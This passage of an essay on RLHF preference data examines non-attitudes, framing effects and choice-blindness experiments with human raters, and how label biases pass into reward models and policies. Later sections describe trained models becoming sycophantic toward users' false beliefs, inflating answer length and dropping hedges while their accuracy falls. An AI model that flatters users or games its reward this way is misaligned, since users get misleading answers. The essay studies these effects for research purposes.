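The usual feedback equation assumes that the rater already values the two answers and that the label records this valuation with some error. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no stored valuation and construct one when asked, from whatever the question makes salient. On this view, when Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, neither answer was a true preference plus error.

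The political scientist Philip Converse raised a more drastic possibility in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), that many people have no settled opinion at all. He studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question asked whether the government should leave matters such as electric power and housing to private business. The answers changed so much that they fitted a population in which a minority held a firm opinion and everyone else answered at random. These random answers became known as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to RLHF, add that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results shift dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

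Christopher Achen challenged Converse's interpretation in 1975, arguing that vague questions could produce the same instability among people whose attitudes hardly changed. John Zaller took a middle position in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), proposing that people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from the ones that come to mind. His account would fit a rater torn between the user's freedom and the user's safety.

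These accounts differ in what a developer can expect from a better screen. If a poor screen obscures a preference the rater already has, a better one should reveal it. If the rater forms the preference while answering, a better screen may produce steadier answers, but another equally good screen may produce different answers that are just as steady. If the rater has no attitude at all, there is no preference for a better screen to reveal.

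### The rational agent beneath the errors

Economists met this problem when giving policy advice. They had long judged policies by how well the policies satisfied people's preferences, which is hard to do if preferences change with the framing. A common solution was to treat the changes as mistakes and work out what each person would have chosen without them. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden named this approach "preference purification" and criticised it in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argued that it pictures a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with its choices. Psychologists have plenty of evidence about attention, memory and habit, which make up the shell, but no comparable evidence that there is a rational agent inside it.

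A cafeteria customer might pick cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with full information, unlimited attention, perfect logic and complete self-control, the customer might still want whichever is in front. No rule of logic requires anyone to like fruit more than cake, or to like either one equally wherever it is placed. An economist who insists that the customer "really" prefers one of them has assumed the stable preference that the evidence called into question.

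The preference model in RLHF has the same two parts. The scores r(A) and r(B) stand for the consistent agent, and the random term stands for the shell. Fitting the model produces scores from any set of choices, even coin tosses, whether or not any rater holds the valuation those scores describe.

The critique applies less well to labelling than to cafeterias, however, because many labelling questions are partly factual. A rater who approves the wrong dose has made an error whatever their tastes. On the parts that are not factual, raters may still have stable preferences, although the critique does show that removing their mistakes would not guarantee this. Whether a given rater has a stable view is largely an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by asking the same person again.

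### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues propose to do this systematically by sorting labels into four types, according to how much a developer can learn from each about the rater's values.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | Large swings on content that offers no reason to prefer anything | Exclude it or give it less weight |
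| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, carelessness or misuse of the scale | Scores that make no sense, such as a high mark for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not yet a firm one | Similar answers over time and across wordings | Train on it |

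They regard the types as regions of a continuum rather than sealed boxes. In their notation, a rater's hidden preference between two answers can be 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means there is none. A single label can't reveal which, since a rater with no preference still has to click on something. The remedy is to ask again with one thing changed and compute

consistency = (repeated items that receive the same answer) / (all repeated items).

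Asking a rater the same question again at a later date, with nothing else changed, tests for non-attitudes. When there are two options, consistency near 0.5 is no better than chance. Changing the wording tests for constructed preferences, and swapping the order of the answers tests for shortcuts such as always picking the left one. Researchers can also correlate a rater's answers to different items that involve the same value, such as privacy. The researchers suggest treating scores within about 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale as the same answer.

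A rater can pass all of these tests and still mislead the developer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent.

### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for unstable ratings in PRISM, an existing dataset of 8,011 conversations between people around the world and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see.

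Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. In the most striking case, a participant wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the participant scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases, including this one, to non-attitudes. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. Four cases were artefacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that repeated the user's message. Only one case looked like a genuine but unsettled preference.

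The 44 cases show that such swings occur, but not how often, because the search kept only large gaps. Kirk and colleagues had themselves compared the ratings a participant gave to identical replies to the same prompt, without requiring a minimum gap. The median difference was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. These figures are not good evidence of stability, since most of these replies came from related models and appeared together on one screen.

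Some of the 44 cases may have the same weakness. After the opening message, PRISM offered two replies at a time from a single model, and the two could be identical. One of the 44 is a reply to a participant's thanks for investment advice, scored 100 and 50. It seems more likely that both copies appeared together than that the participant had the same conversation twice. If so, the gap is not evidence of change over time, and the participant may have used the sliders just to mark a winner.

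The three scores for the greeting must have come from more than one screen, since no screen showed three replies from the same model. An opening greeting appeared beside replies from up to three other models, and the participant could have scored it relative to those. A plain greeting might get 100 next to three clumsy ones and 10 next to three charming ones. The alternatives would then explain the difference, and the participant might have a good reason for each score.

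The classification's result also depends partly on an assumption in the coding scheme. All 18 swings on generic exchanges were classified as non-attitudes because the scheme treats a greeting as something nobody could plausibly have a preference about, although some people do dislike cheerful chatbots.

In their main text, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) were inconsistent. In an appendix that uses a wider pool, they report 24,138 of 43,933 (55%). The wider pool is about as large as the set of 42,306 head-to-head comparisons between models that Kirk and colleagues count in PRISM, so it may consist largely of different models' answers to one prompt. If so, the 55% mostly shows people giving different scores to different answers, as they should. The same caution applies to the claim that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on more than half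 of similar pairs (56%), because that figure is close to the rate in the wider pool.

### The same request in different words

The evidence on wording comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged the prompts in three of the pairs equivalent.

| Subject of the pair | People who rated both | Average scores | Gap over 30 points |
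|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%) had a gap of more than 30 points. One person gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

With only three pairs, the headline figure depends heavily on which ones the dataset happened to include. Nearly everyone considered both Goldman Sachs questions harmless, so their scores could differ only slightly. Without that pair the figure rises to 23%, and with more pairs like it the figure would have been lower.

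Whether the paired prompts are equivalent is also debatable. One reactor prompt asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. The other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, and a rater might think an operator could at least have a reason to want maximum power. In the app pair, one prompt rules out exploiting the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

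The averages suggest that raters responded differently to the two technical pairs. The average for the reactor prompts moved by 15 points, so the wording, or a real difference between the requests, pushed raters in a common direction. In the app pair, more than a fifth of raters moved by over 30 points, but the average moved by only one, so their shifts must have largely cancelled out. That looks more like uncertainty about a borderline request than a shared response to its wording. Nobody in this comparison rated exactly the same prompt twice, so there is no way to tell how many of the large gaps would have appeared without rewording.

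These raters were judging the prompts, so the wording that varied was in the example itself and would be part of a reward model's input. The result therefore doesn't show how much the same people's scores would change if a developer altered the instructions or layout.

A follow-up survey by Ghafouri and colleagues adds little, because it had only 15 participants. They rated two pairs of reworded harm prompts, and the average shift was 17.7 points, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair (p = 0.025). Two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more at least once. The survey materials also changed the wording around the example, from how much participants "like" an answer to how much they "prefer" it, but the reported results concern the two harm pairs.

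### Filtering out the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis they could not use repeated ratings, so they measured inconsistency in another way. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (variance expected if the rater's scores were grouped at random).

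A ratio far below 1 means that the rater gives similar scores to all prompts on a theme. But those prompts can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones will have a higher ratio than a rater who gives them all 100.

The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively. The scale's upper limit could produce much of this pattern by itself. For example, two raters might score five prompts on one theme and five harmless prompts that everybody scores 0. The lenient rater gives the prompts on the theme 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The strict rater would add 40 points to each, but the scale stops at 100, so the scores are 60, 80, 100, 100 and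 100. Neither rater has contradicted themselves, but the lenient rater's ratio is about 0.69 and the strict rater's is about 0.14. Filtering by this ratio would remove the lenient rater and raise the average harm score.

The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, excluding the less consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and excluding the more consistent half changed it on 11. Adding the two counts gives 28 flips, or 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from.

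Even 11% would matter to a developer, since it means the choice of raters decides some safety labels. But it is weak evidence that the removed raters had no real opinions, because any filter that favours strict raters will flip some close verdicts, and *PluriHarms* deliberately selects prompts on which people disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering would produce a better reward model.

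### Swapped choices

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. Many went on to give reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the experiment to RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, participants saw a new page with one reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and a request to justify the choice. On four trials per person, 200 in all, the page showed the reply the participant had rejected. Participants could not see the other reply.

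Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. In one case, a participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu takes the result as a challenge to the idea that labels reflect stable internal states. But the swap took place after participants had chosen, so a normal labelling platform would have stored their original choices for training, whatever they wrote on the next page. The swap would corrupt a label only if the platform stored the wrong answer or invited the rater to revise the choice. Wu separately tests how corrupted labels affect reward models, but the 91% figure is not an estimate of how many real labels are corrupt.

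What the experiment does measure is how well people remember a text they have just read, and whether they will tell a website that it has made a mistake. Twenty of the 50 participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of those described the manipulation afterwards without having objected to a single one. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the reply was not the one they had chosen. The content of the justifications gives a more mixed picture:

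| What the justification drew on | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The reply originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped reply | 21.0% |
| Neither; too vague to trace | 35.5% |
| An explicit objection | 9.0% |

So more participants gave reasons that fitted their real choice than reasons that fitted the substitute. Even praise for the substitute need not contradict the original choice, because someone who slightly prefers A can usually find something nice to say about B, especially after being told they picked it.

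The experiment is a bigger problem for developers who rely on raters' written reasons. In a fifth of the swaps, people justified the choice attributed to them by citing features of a reply they had rejected, so a fluent justification is poor evidence of why a rater chose an answer or whether they would choose it again. Wu also cites work in which people who were misled into thinking they had chosen a particular face tended to favour it in later choices. This supports the constructive view better, because the preference itself changed. The equivalent test in RLHF would present the same two replies again after the swap, but Wu leaves the stability of repeated choices to future research.

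### Weak preferences and coin tosses

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared two replies to their own past questions to ChatGPT, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier judgements. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", although the sample is small enough that this difference could be chance. The scale also allowed "about the same", so a mismatch wasn't always a reversal.

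Leaving ties aside, at least two different populations would produce 68% agreement. In one, every rater has a weak preference on every pair and picks the favoured reply 80% of the time. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In the other, raters have completely firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, so they agree with themselves in 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68 of cases. Non-attitudes therefore account for none of the pairs in the first population and 64% in the second. A third session wouldn't help, because both populations would give the same answer all three times in 52% of cases. Telling them apart would take many more repeats, or some other sign of which pairs the raters care about.

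One defence, which Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept, is that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts simply has a weak preference. The Bradley–Terry model can easily represent this as a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. But the 75% is an average over some set of contexts. Suppose the rater picks A 95% of the time when the instructions stress directness and 55% of the time when they stress safety. The average is 75% only if both kinds of instruction are equally common. So although the rater does prefer A, the measured strength of that preference depends partly on what the developer asked.

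Another defence is that statisticians already have noise models rich enough for all this. One common extension gives each rater a consistency parameter α:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α × (r(A) − r(B))).

When α is 0, the probability is 50% whatever the scores, so the model can represent a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that an absent preference and one that depends on the frame need different treatment, and that adding parameters to a single noise model makes them harder to tell apart. But a model could include a separate term for the frame. The greater difficulty is that the same rater may have firm views about medical advice and none about greetings, and one label per rater and pair is hardly enough to distinguish the two cases. To estimate the effect of a frame, the developer also has to vary it and record which version each rater saw.

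Many comparisons don't raise these problems, because one answer is clearly better. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher in law and in science and technology than in the arts and daily life, as one would expect if some comparisons depend on facts and others on taste. Shared instructions can inflate agreement, but they would be unlikely to produce this much among people who had no views about the reports.

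High reliability in pooled data is weaker evidence that individuals have settled judgements. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human ratings into random halves and found nearly the same overall preferences in both, with a reliability of about 0.97. Averages over enough people can be that steady even if the individuals are not. People who disagree with each other can also each have a steady judgement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which measured similarity rather than preference, annotators rated how similar two responses were, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. No repeat differed by more than one point on a five-point scale, although the annotators agreed only modestly with each other about overall similarity.

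Carelessness must explain some inconsistency too. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. But a rater can pass a check and lose concentration ten items later, and Ghafouri and colleagues' artefact category includes people who seem not to have read the response. Watching how people read is more informative. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. The first pattern suggests that some disagreement comes from haste and might be reduced if raters worked more slowly. The second suggests that other raters disagree because they are still undecided after looking at both responses repeatedly, and telling them to pay attention is unlikely to give them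 a preference.

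## How framing effects enter the reward model and the policy

A rater with no preference between two answers still has to pick one, and the developer trains on that pick along with all the others. How such picks affect the trained system depends on whether the framing pushes many of them the same way, and whether that push correlates with a feature of the answers' text. For example, raters who are asked "Which answer is safer?" favour cautious answers. The reward model never receives that question, but it can learn to score caution highly because caution shows in the text.

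### A framing term in the Bradley–Terry model

The log-odds of choosing A are the logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B. Under the Bradley–Terry model they equal r(A) − r(B). A framing effect adds a second term:

log-odds = r(A) − r(B) + b(z_A − z_B)

The feature z is something the presentation makes salient, such as an answer's caution or its place on the screen. The number b is how strongly the presentation pulls raters towards that feature. In the invented cases below, the true gap r(A) − r(B) is 0.5, so 62% of raters would choose A if nothing pulled on them. (This assumes that the raters have a settled valuation, which some of them may not.)

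Suppose that raters lean towards whichever answer is on the left, with a bonus of 1 in log-odds. The log-odds of choosing A are then 1.5 when it is on the left and −0.5 when it is on the right, so raters choose it 81.8% and 37.8% of the time. A developer who counterbalances the sides records A in about 59.8% of the labels, which corresponds to a gap of 0.40 instead of the true 0.5. A bonus of any size shrinks the gap without changing its sign, although a bonus of 3 would leave a gap of only 0.09. Developers who record the sides can recover the true gap exactly by averaging the two log-odds instead of the two shares.

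Now suppose the software always puts the newest model's answer on the left, and this is A, the better answer. A then wins 81.8% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap is 1.5, three times the true one. If the worse answer had always been on the left, the gap would have been −0.5 and the reward model would have ranked the worse answer higher. The reward model isn't given the answers' positions, but it may learn to recognise the newest model's style and give that style the bonus wherever it appears. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related kind of confounding, in which users' unrecorded aims affect both the prompts they write and the answers they prefer. It recommends that developers vary such factors deliberately instead of collecting data passively.

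In the drug example, let B be more cautious than A by 1, so z_A − z_B = −1. When raters are asked which answer is more helpful, they feel no pull towards caution (b = 0) and 62% choose A. When they are asked which is safer (b = 1), their log-odds of choosing A are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and 38% choose A. A developer who pools equal numbers of both labels records a 50–50 split and fits a gap of 0, which is wrong for both questions. If 80% of the labels come from the "helpful" question, the fitted gap is 0.30. The arithmetic would be the same if the labels came from two wordings intended as the same question, rather than from two different questions.

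The last column of the table gives the share of the trained policy's A and B answers that are A, assuming the starting model gives both equally often and τ is 0.5.

| Labels | Raters choosing A | Fitted gap | Policy giving A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No framing | 62% | 0.50 | 73% |
| Left-side bonus, sides balanced | 60% | 0.40 | 69% |
| Left-side bonus, A always on the left | 82% | 1.50 | 95% |
| "Helpful" and "safer", pooled equally | 50% | 0 | 50% |
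| "Safer" only | 38% | −0.50 | 27% |

Showing each response equally often on each side cancels the bonus raters give to one side, because A gets the bonus half of the time and B gets it the other half. B is the more cautious response whichever question the rater reads, so pooling ratings from the different questions cannot cancel a bonus for caution.

The cases also show the limits of the consistency parameter α, which multiplies the gap. A positive α can change a gap of 0.5 to 0.40 but not to −0.5. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a single fixed parameter is inadequate for real feedback, where biases are systematic and depend on context.

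### Why more raters do not help

Collecting more labels does not reduce a bias that all raters have. When A is always on the left, the share of 10,000 raters who choose A would typically be within about 0.4 percentage points of 81.8%, far from the 62% who would choose it without the bonus.

A bias can shift the preference data even if only some raters share it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that the strain of working with distressing material might lead raters to favour answers that offer comfort quickly. Suppose that a fifth of the labels come from raters under this strain, and that it raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall share of labels favouring the comforting answer then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. This happens even if every rater works independently,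 because the strain biases the affected raters in the same direction.

A shift of 3 points adds only ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12 to the gap in reward. But it multiplies the policy's odds of giving the comforting answer rather than the other by exp(0.12 / τ), which is about 3.3 when τ is 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their figures for illustration and have no data showing that strain affects preference labels in this way. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation.

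A shared bias may raise a reward model's accuracy on the usual test because it makes the labels easier to predict. In the case where A is always on the left, a model that ranks A first will agree with 82% of new labels from the same interface, compared with 62% if there were no bonus for the left position. Testing on labels from a second presentation does not always expose the problem. Kern and colleagues trained classifiers on labels from different screen designs, and the classifiers did no better on labels from their own design than on labels from the others.

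### What the labels cannot settle

Suppose that a developer collects every label under one wording, and define a new score, s = r + bz. The formula for the log-odds becomes

log-odds = s(A) − s(B),

which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with no framing at all. One person could maintain that raters value r and that the wording adds a pull of b. Another could maintain that raters value s and that the wording adds nothing. They would predict the same probability for every possible pair of answers, so no number of labels could settle the matter. The reward model, which has no separate place for b, learns s.

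Adding the same number to every answer's score leaves the policy unchanged, but adding bz changes it because answers differ in z. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that, for preference data in general, many reward functions explain the same comparisons however large the sample, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

Adding a second presentation helps only partly. Suppose the developer had meant both "helpful" and "safer" as ways of asking about overall quality. The log-odds estimated from the labels are 0.5 under one wording and −0.5 under the other, so the wordings differ by 1 in how strongly they favour caution. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly.

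| What is true of the raters | True gap | Pull of "helpful" towards caution | Pull of "safer" towards caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" measures quality correctly | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| "Safer" measures quality correctly | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Each is wrong by the same amount | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The policy should favour A under the first account and B under the second. A third wording would add one equation and one unknown pull, so the developer would still be one equation short.

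The left-side bonus is an exception to this argument only because the developer assumes that the two orders have equal and opposite effects. Under that assumption, balancing the sides gives the right sign and averaging the log-odds gives the right size. Hardly anyone would dispute the assumption for left and right, but there is no equally obvious midpoint between "helpful" and "safer", or between "saved" and "die".

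Economists have worked on the same problem. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that, under plausible restrictions, choices can reveal the preferences of people who choose consistently across frames. In the drug example, if we ignore random noise and assume that the word "safer" can only push raters towards B, the 38% who choose A when asked about safety would also choose A when asked about helpfulness. Likewise, the 38% who choose B when asked about helpfulness would also choose B when asked about safety. The remaining 24% or so switch, so their choices don't show which answer they prefer. The share of raters who prefer A is therefore between 38% and 62%. Narrowing that range requires evidence of how preferences relate to sensitivity to the frame, since the people who switch may differ from those who don't.

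Benkert and Netzer (2018), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, ask when choices under different frames reveal enough for a government to pick the frame that serves people best. This is possible under some models of behaviour but not others. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that simplicity alone will not identify the right model, so a developer could not rely on choosing the simplest one that fits the labels.

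### Reversing labels on purpose

Framing-free labels don't exist, so nobody can measure the damage from framing by comparing real labels with them. Wu instead reversed the recorded choice in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset, trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels. One reward model used DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and the other used Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion.

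Wu measured the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one. The margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs the model ranks in the recorded order, hardly changed at first. For DeBERTa, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels are random.

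The Bradley–Terry model predicts much of this. Reversing a random share s of the labels turns a choice share of p into

0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5),

so, as with misclicks, the majority survives as long as s is below a half. For the pair with a true gap of 0.5, reversing 10% of the labels turns 62% into 59.8%, almost exactly what the balanced left-side bonus did. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can survive a large loss of margin.

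A smaller margin is not necessarily harmful by itself. Halving every gap has the same effect on the policy as doubling τ, so a developer can compensate by lowering τ. The changes in ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong while about 5% went from wrong to right. Some of those changes might also appear between two models trained on identical labels from different random starting points, but a reward model can clearly change while its accuracy stays steady.

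Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. Framing can also change a choice most easily on close pairs, since a pull of 0.4 overturns a gap of 0.3 but not a gap of 2. Wu's result is somewhat surprising, because under the usual loss a wrong label on a clear pair shifts the scores more than a wrong label on a close one. The finding therefore needs to be repeated on other data.

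Wu used best-of-N selection to test how label corruption affects a system's output. In this simple substitute for full training, the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N candidate answers. Wu used 200 prompts with up to 64 candidates each and judged the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The improvement from selection fell from 0.335 to roughly zero as the share of reversed labels rose to 50%. The scores that each corrupted model gave its own picks still rose with N, because the best of 64 scores is on average higher than the best of two, even if the scores are meaningless. A developer who tracks only those scores will therefore see apparent progress with any reward model.

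The 0.335 is probably too favorable, since a reward model scored picks made by itself or a close copy. The percentages are in addition to the errors already in the data, which Wu puts at 10% to 15%.

Wu reversed labels at random rather than through framing. Random reversals resemble a bonus for the left-hand answer when the sides are balanced, because the errors partly cancel. They are a poor model of a question whose framing always favours cautious answers. If framing reversed 16% of labels, always in favour of caution, the reward model would learn to score cautious answers higher. Developers therefore cannot use the thresholds of 16.3% and 32.6% to judge how much framing a reward model can tolerate.

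One of Wu's results does apply to framing effects. As Wu reversed more labels, the correlation between reward score and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. Labels that hold less information about quality may leave a reward model more dependent on surface features.

### Lists, jargon and other features of style

A rater swayed by an answer's length is responding to framing inside the example. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five such features: length, structure (chiefly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to exaggerate that feature. The model then rewrote the exaggerated answer into a plain one, so that both answers in each pair had been rewritten.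 Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models trained on the same public dataset scored the same pairs.

The reward models favoured the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. For structure the figure was only about 15%, because people favoured lists about as often as the reward models did.

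Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 pairs of answers from the training set. When only one answer in a pair had a list or similar structure, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers conclude that reward models magnify slight imbalances in their training data. They report that the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

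Part of the jump from 65.5% to 89.5% needs no such explanation. A choice share of 65.5% corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.64 for structure. If two answers have the same content, that bonus always gives the structured one the higher score, so a reward model that had learned the raters' preference exactly could favour it in 100% of matched pairs.

When the rest of the answer stayed the same, the reward models scored the version with jargon higher far more often than people preferred it. In ordinary training data, jargon may come with other qualities that raters like, such as an expert's attention to detail. A reward model could then learn to score jargon highly even if the jargon itself did not sway any raters. Changing the rater's screen would not remove such a bias, because it comes from the mix of answers in the data.

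Human comparisons can also weaken a reward model's dependence on style. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used regression to estimate how much each of 19 features added to an open reward model's scores, before and after training on the Anthropic collection. The estimated effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, while that of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. Even so, in 26% of pairs the trained model gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected, and rewriting answers in a more positive tone often made such disagreements worse.

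### From a leaning in the labels to a habit of the policy

Suppose raters choose the bulleted version of an answer 57% of the time when the content is identical, and the policy uses bullets in 30% of its answers before training. The reward model learns a bonus of about 0.28 for bullets. In the ideal case, training multiplies the policy's initial odds of using bullets, 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43, by exp(bonus / τ). With τ at 0.1, the odds become about 0.43 × 17 ≈ 7.2, so the raters' slight preference leads the policy to use bullets in 88% of its answers. With τ at 0.5, the share rises only to 43%.

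Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give the most complete account of this process in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. They prove that training increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(r / τ) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. The change is largest when the starting model is split between the two kinds of answer. There is no change if the starting model always corrects the user, because training on a reward can only change the probabilities of answers the model already gives.

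Because the formula averages an exponential, a few answers with very high scores can decide the outcome. In a hypothetical example, every correcting answer scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and 5% score 3, for an average of 0.15. With τ at 2, training makes agreement less common, as the averages would suggest. With τ at 0.5, training is stronger and nearly triples the odds of agreement. A developer who tested only the weaker training would wrongly conclude that stronger training also reduces agreement.

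Shapira and colleagues then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others. So the direction of the bias that the reward model learned from raters predicts whether sycophancy increases or decreases. The models were explicitly instructed to agree or to correct, so the 30% to 40% may not hold for answers they would give without such instructions.

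Full training runs show the same drift for length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a standard algorithm, GRPO, doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper's method, which adjusts the reward for length, raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while the average length barely changed, at 1,178 tokens, so most of the text GRPO added was probably unnecessary.

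The policy will follow a bias in the reward in either direction. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which concerns mathematics training without human feedback, an uncorrected reward favoured short answers, and the policy's answers became 35% shorter. With the strongest correction, they became 34% longer. Neither change made the answers more correct.

Developers have similarly overcorrected reward models based on human preferences. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on school mathematics problems, using a short correct answer, a wordy correct answer and a wrong one. The oldest model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, were less likely to pick the correct answer over the wrong one when the correct answer was wordy. All five tended to score a wrong answer lower when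 it began with an admission of doubt.

Reward models' bias toward confident answers also matters when a developer tries to correct a different problem, such as length. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a length penalty, and its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which adds words and which reward models already score poorly. Some of the lost accuracy might also come from the shorter answers themselves.

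They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. Two policies that start from different places can train on the same corrected reward model and end up with different faults. The developer has to examine the trained policy's answers and check features other than the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that the bias was gone.

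## Which presentation should count

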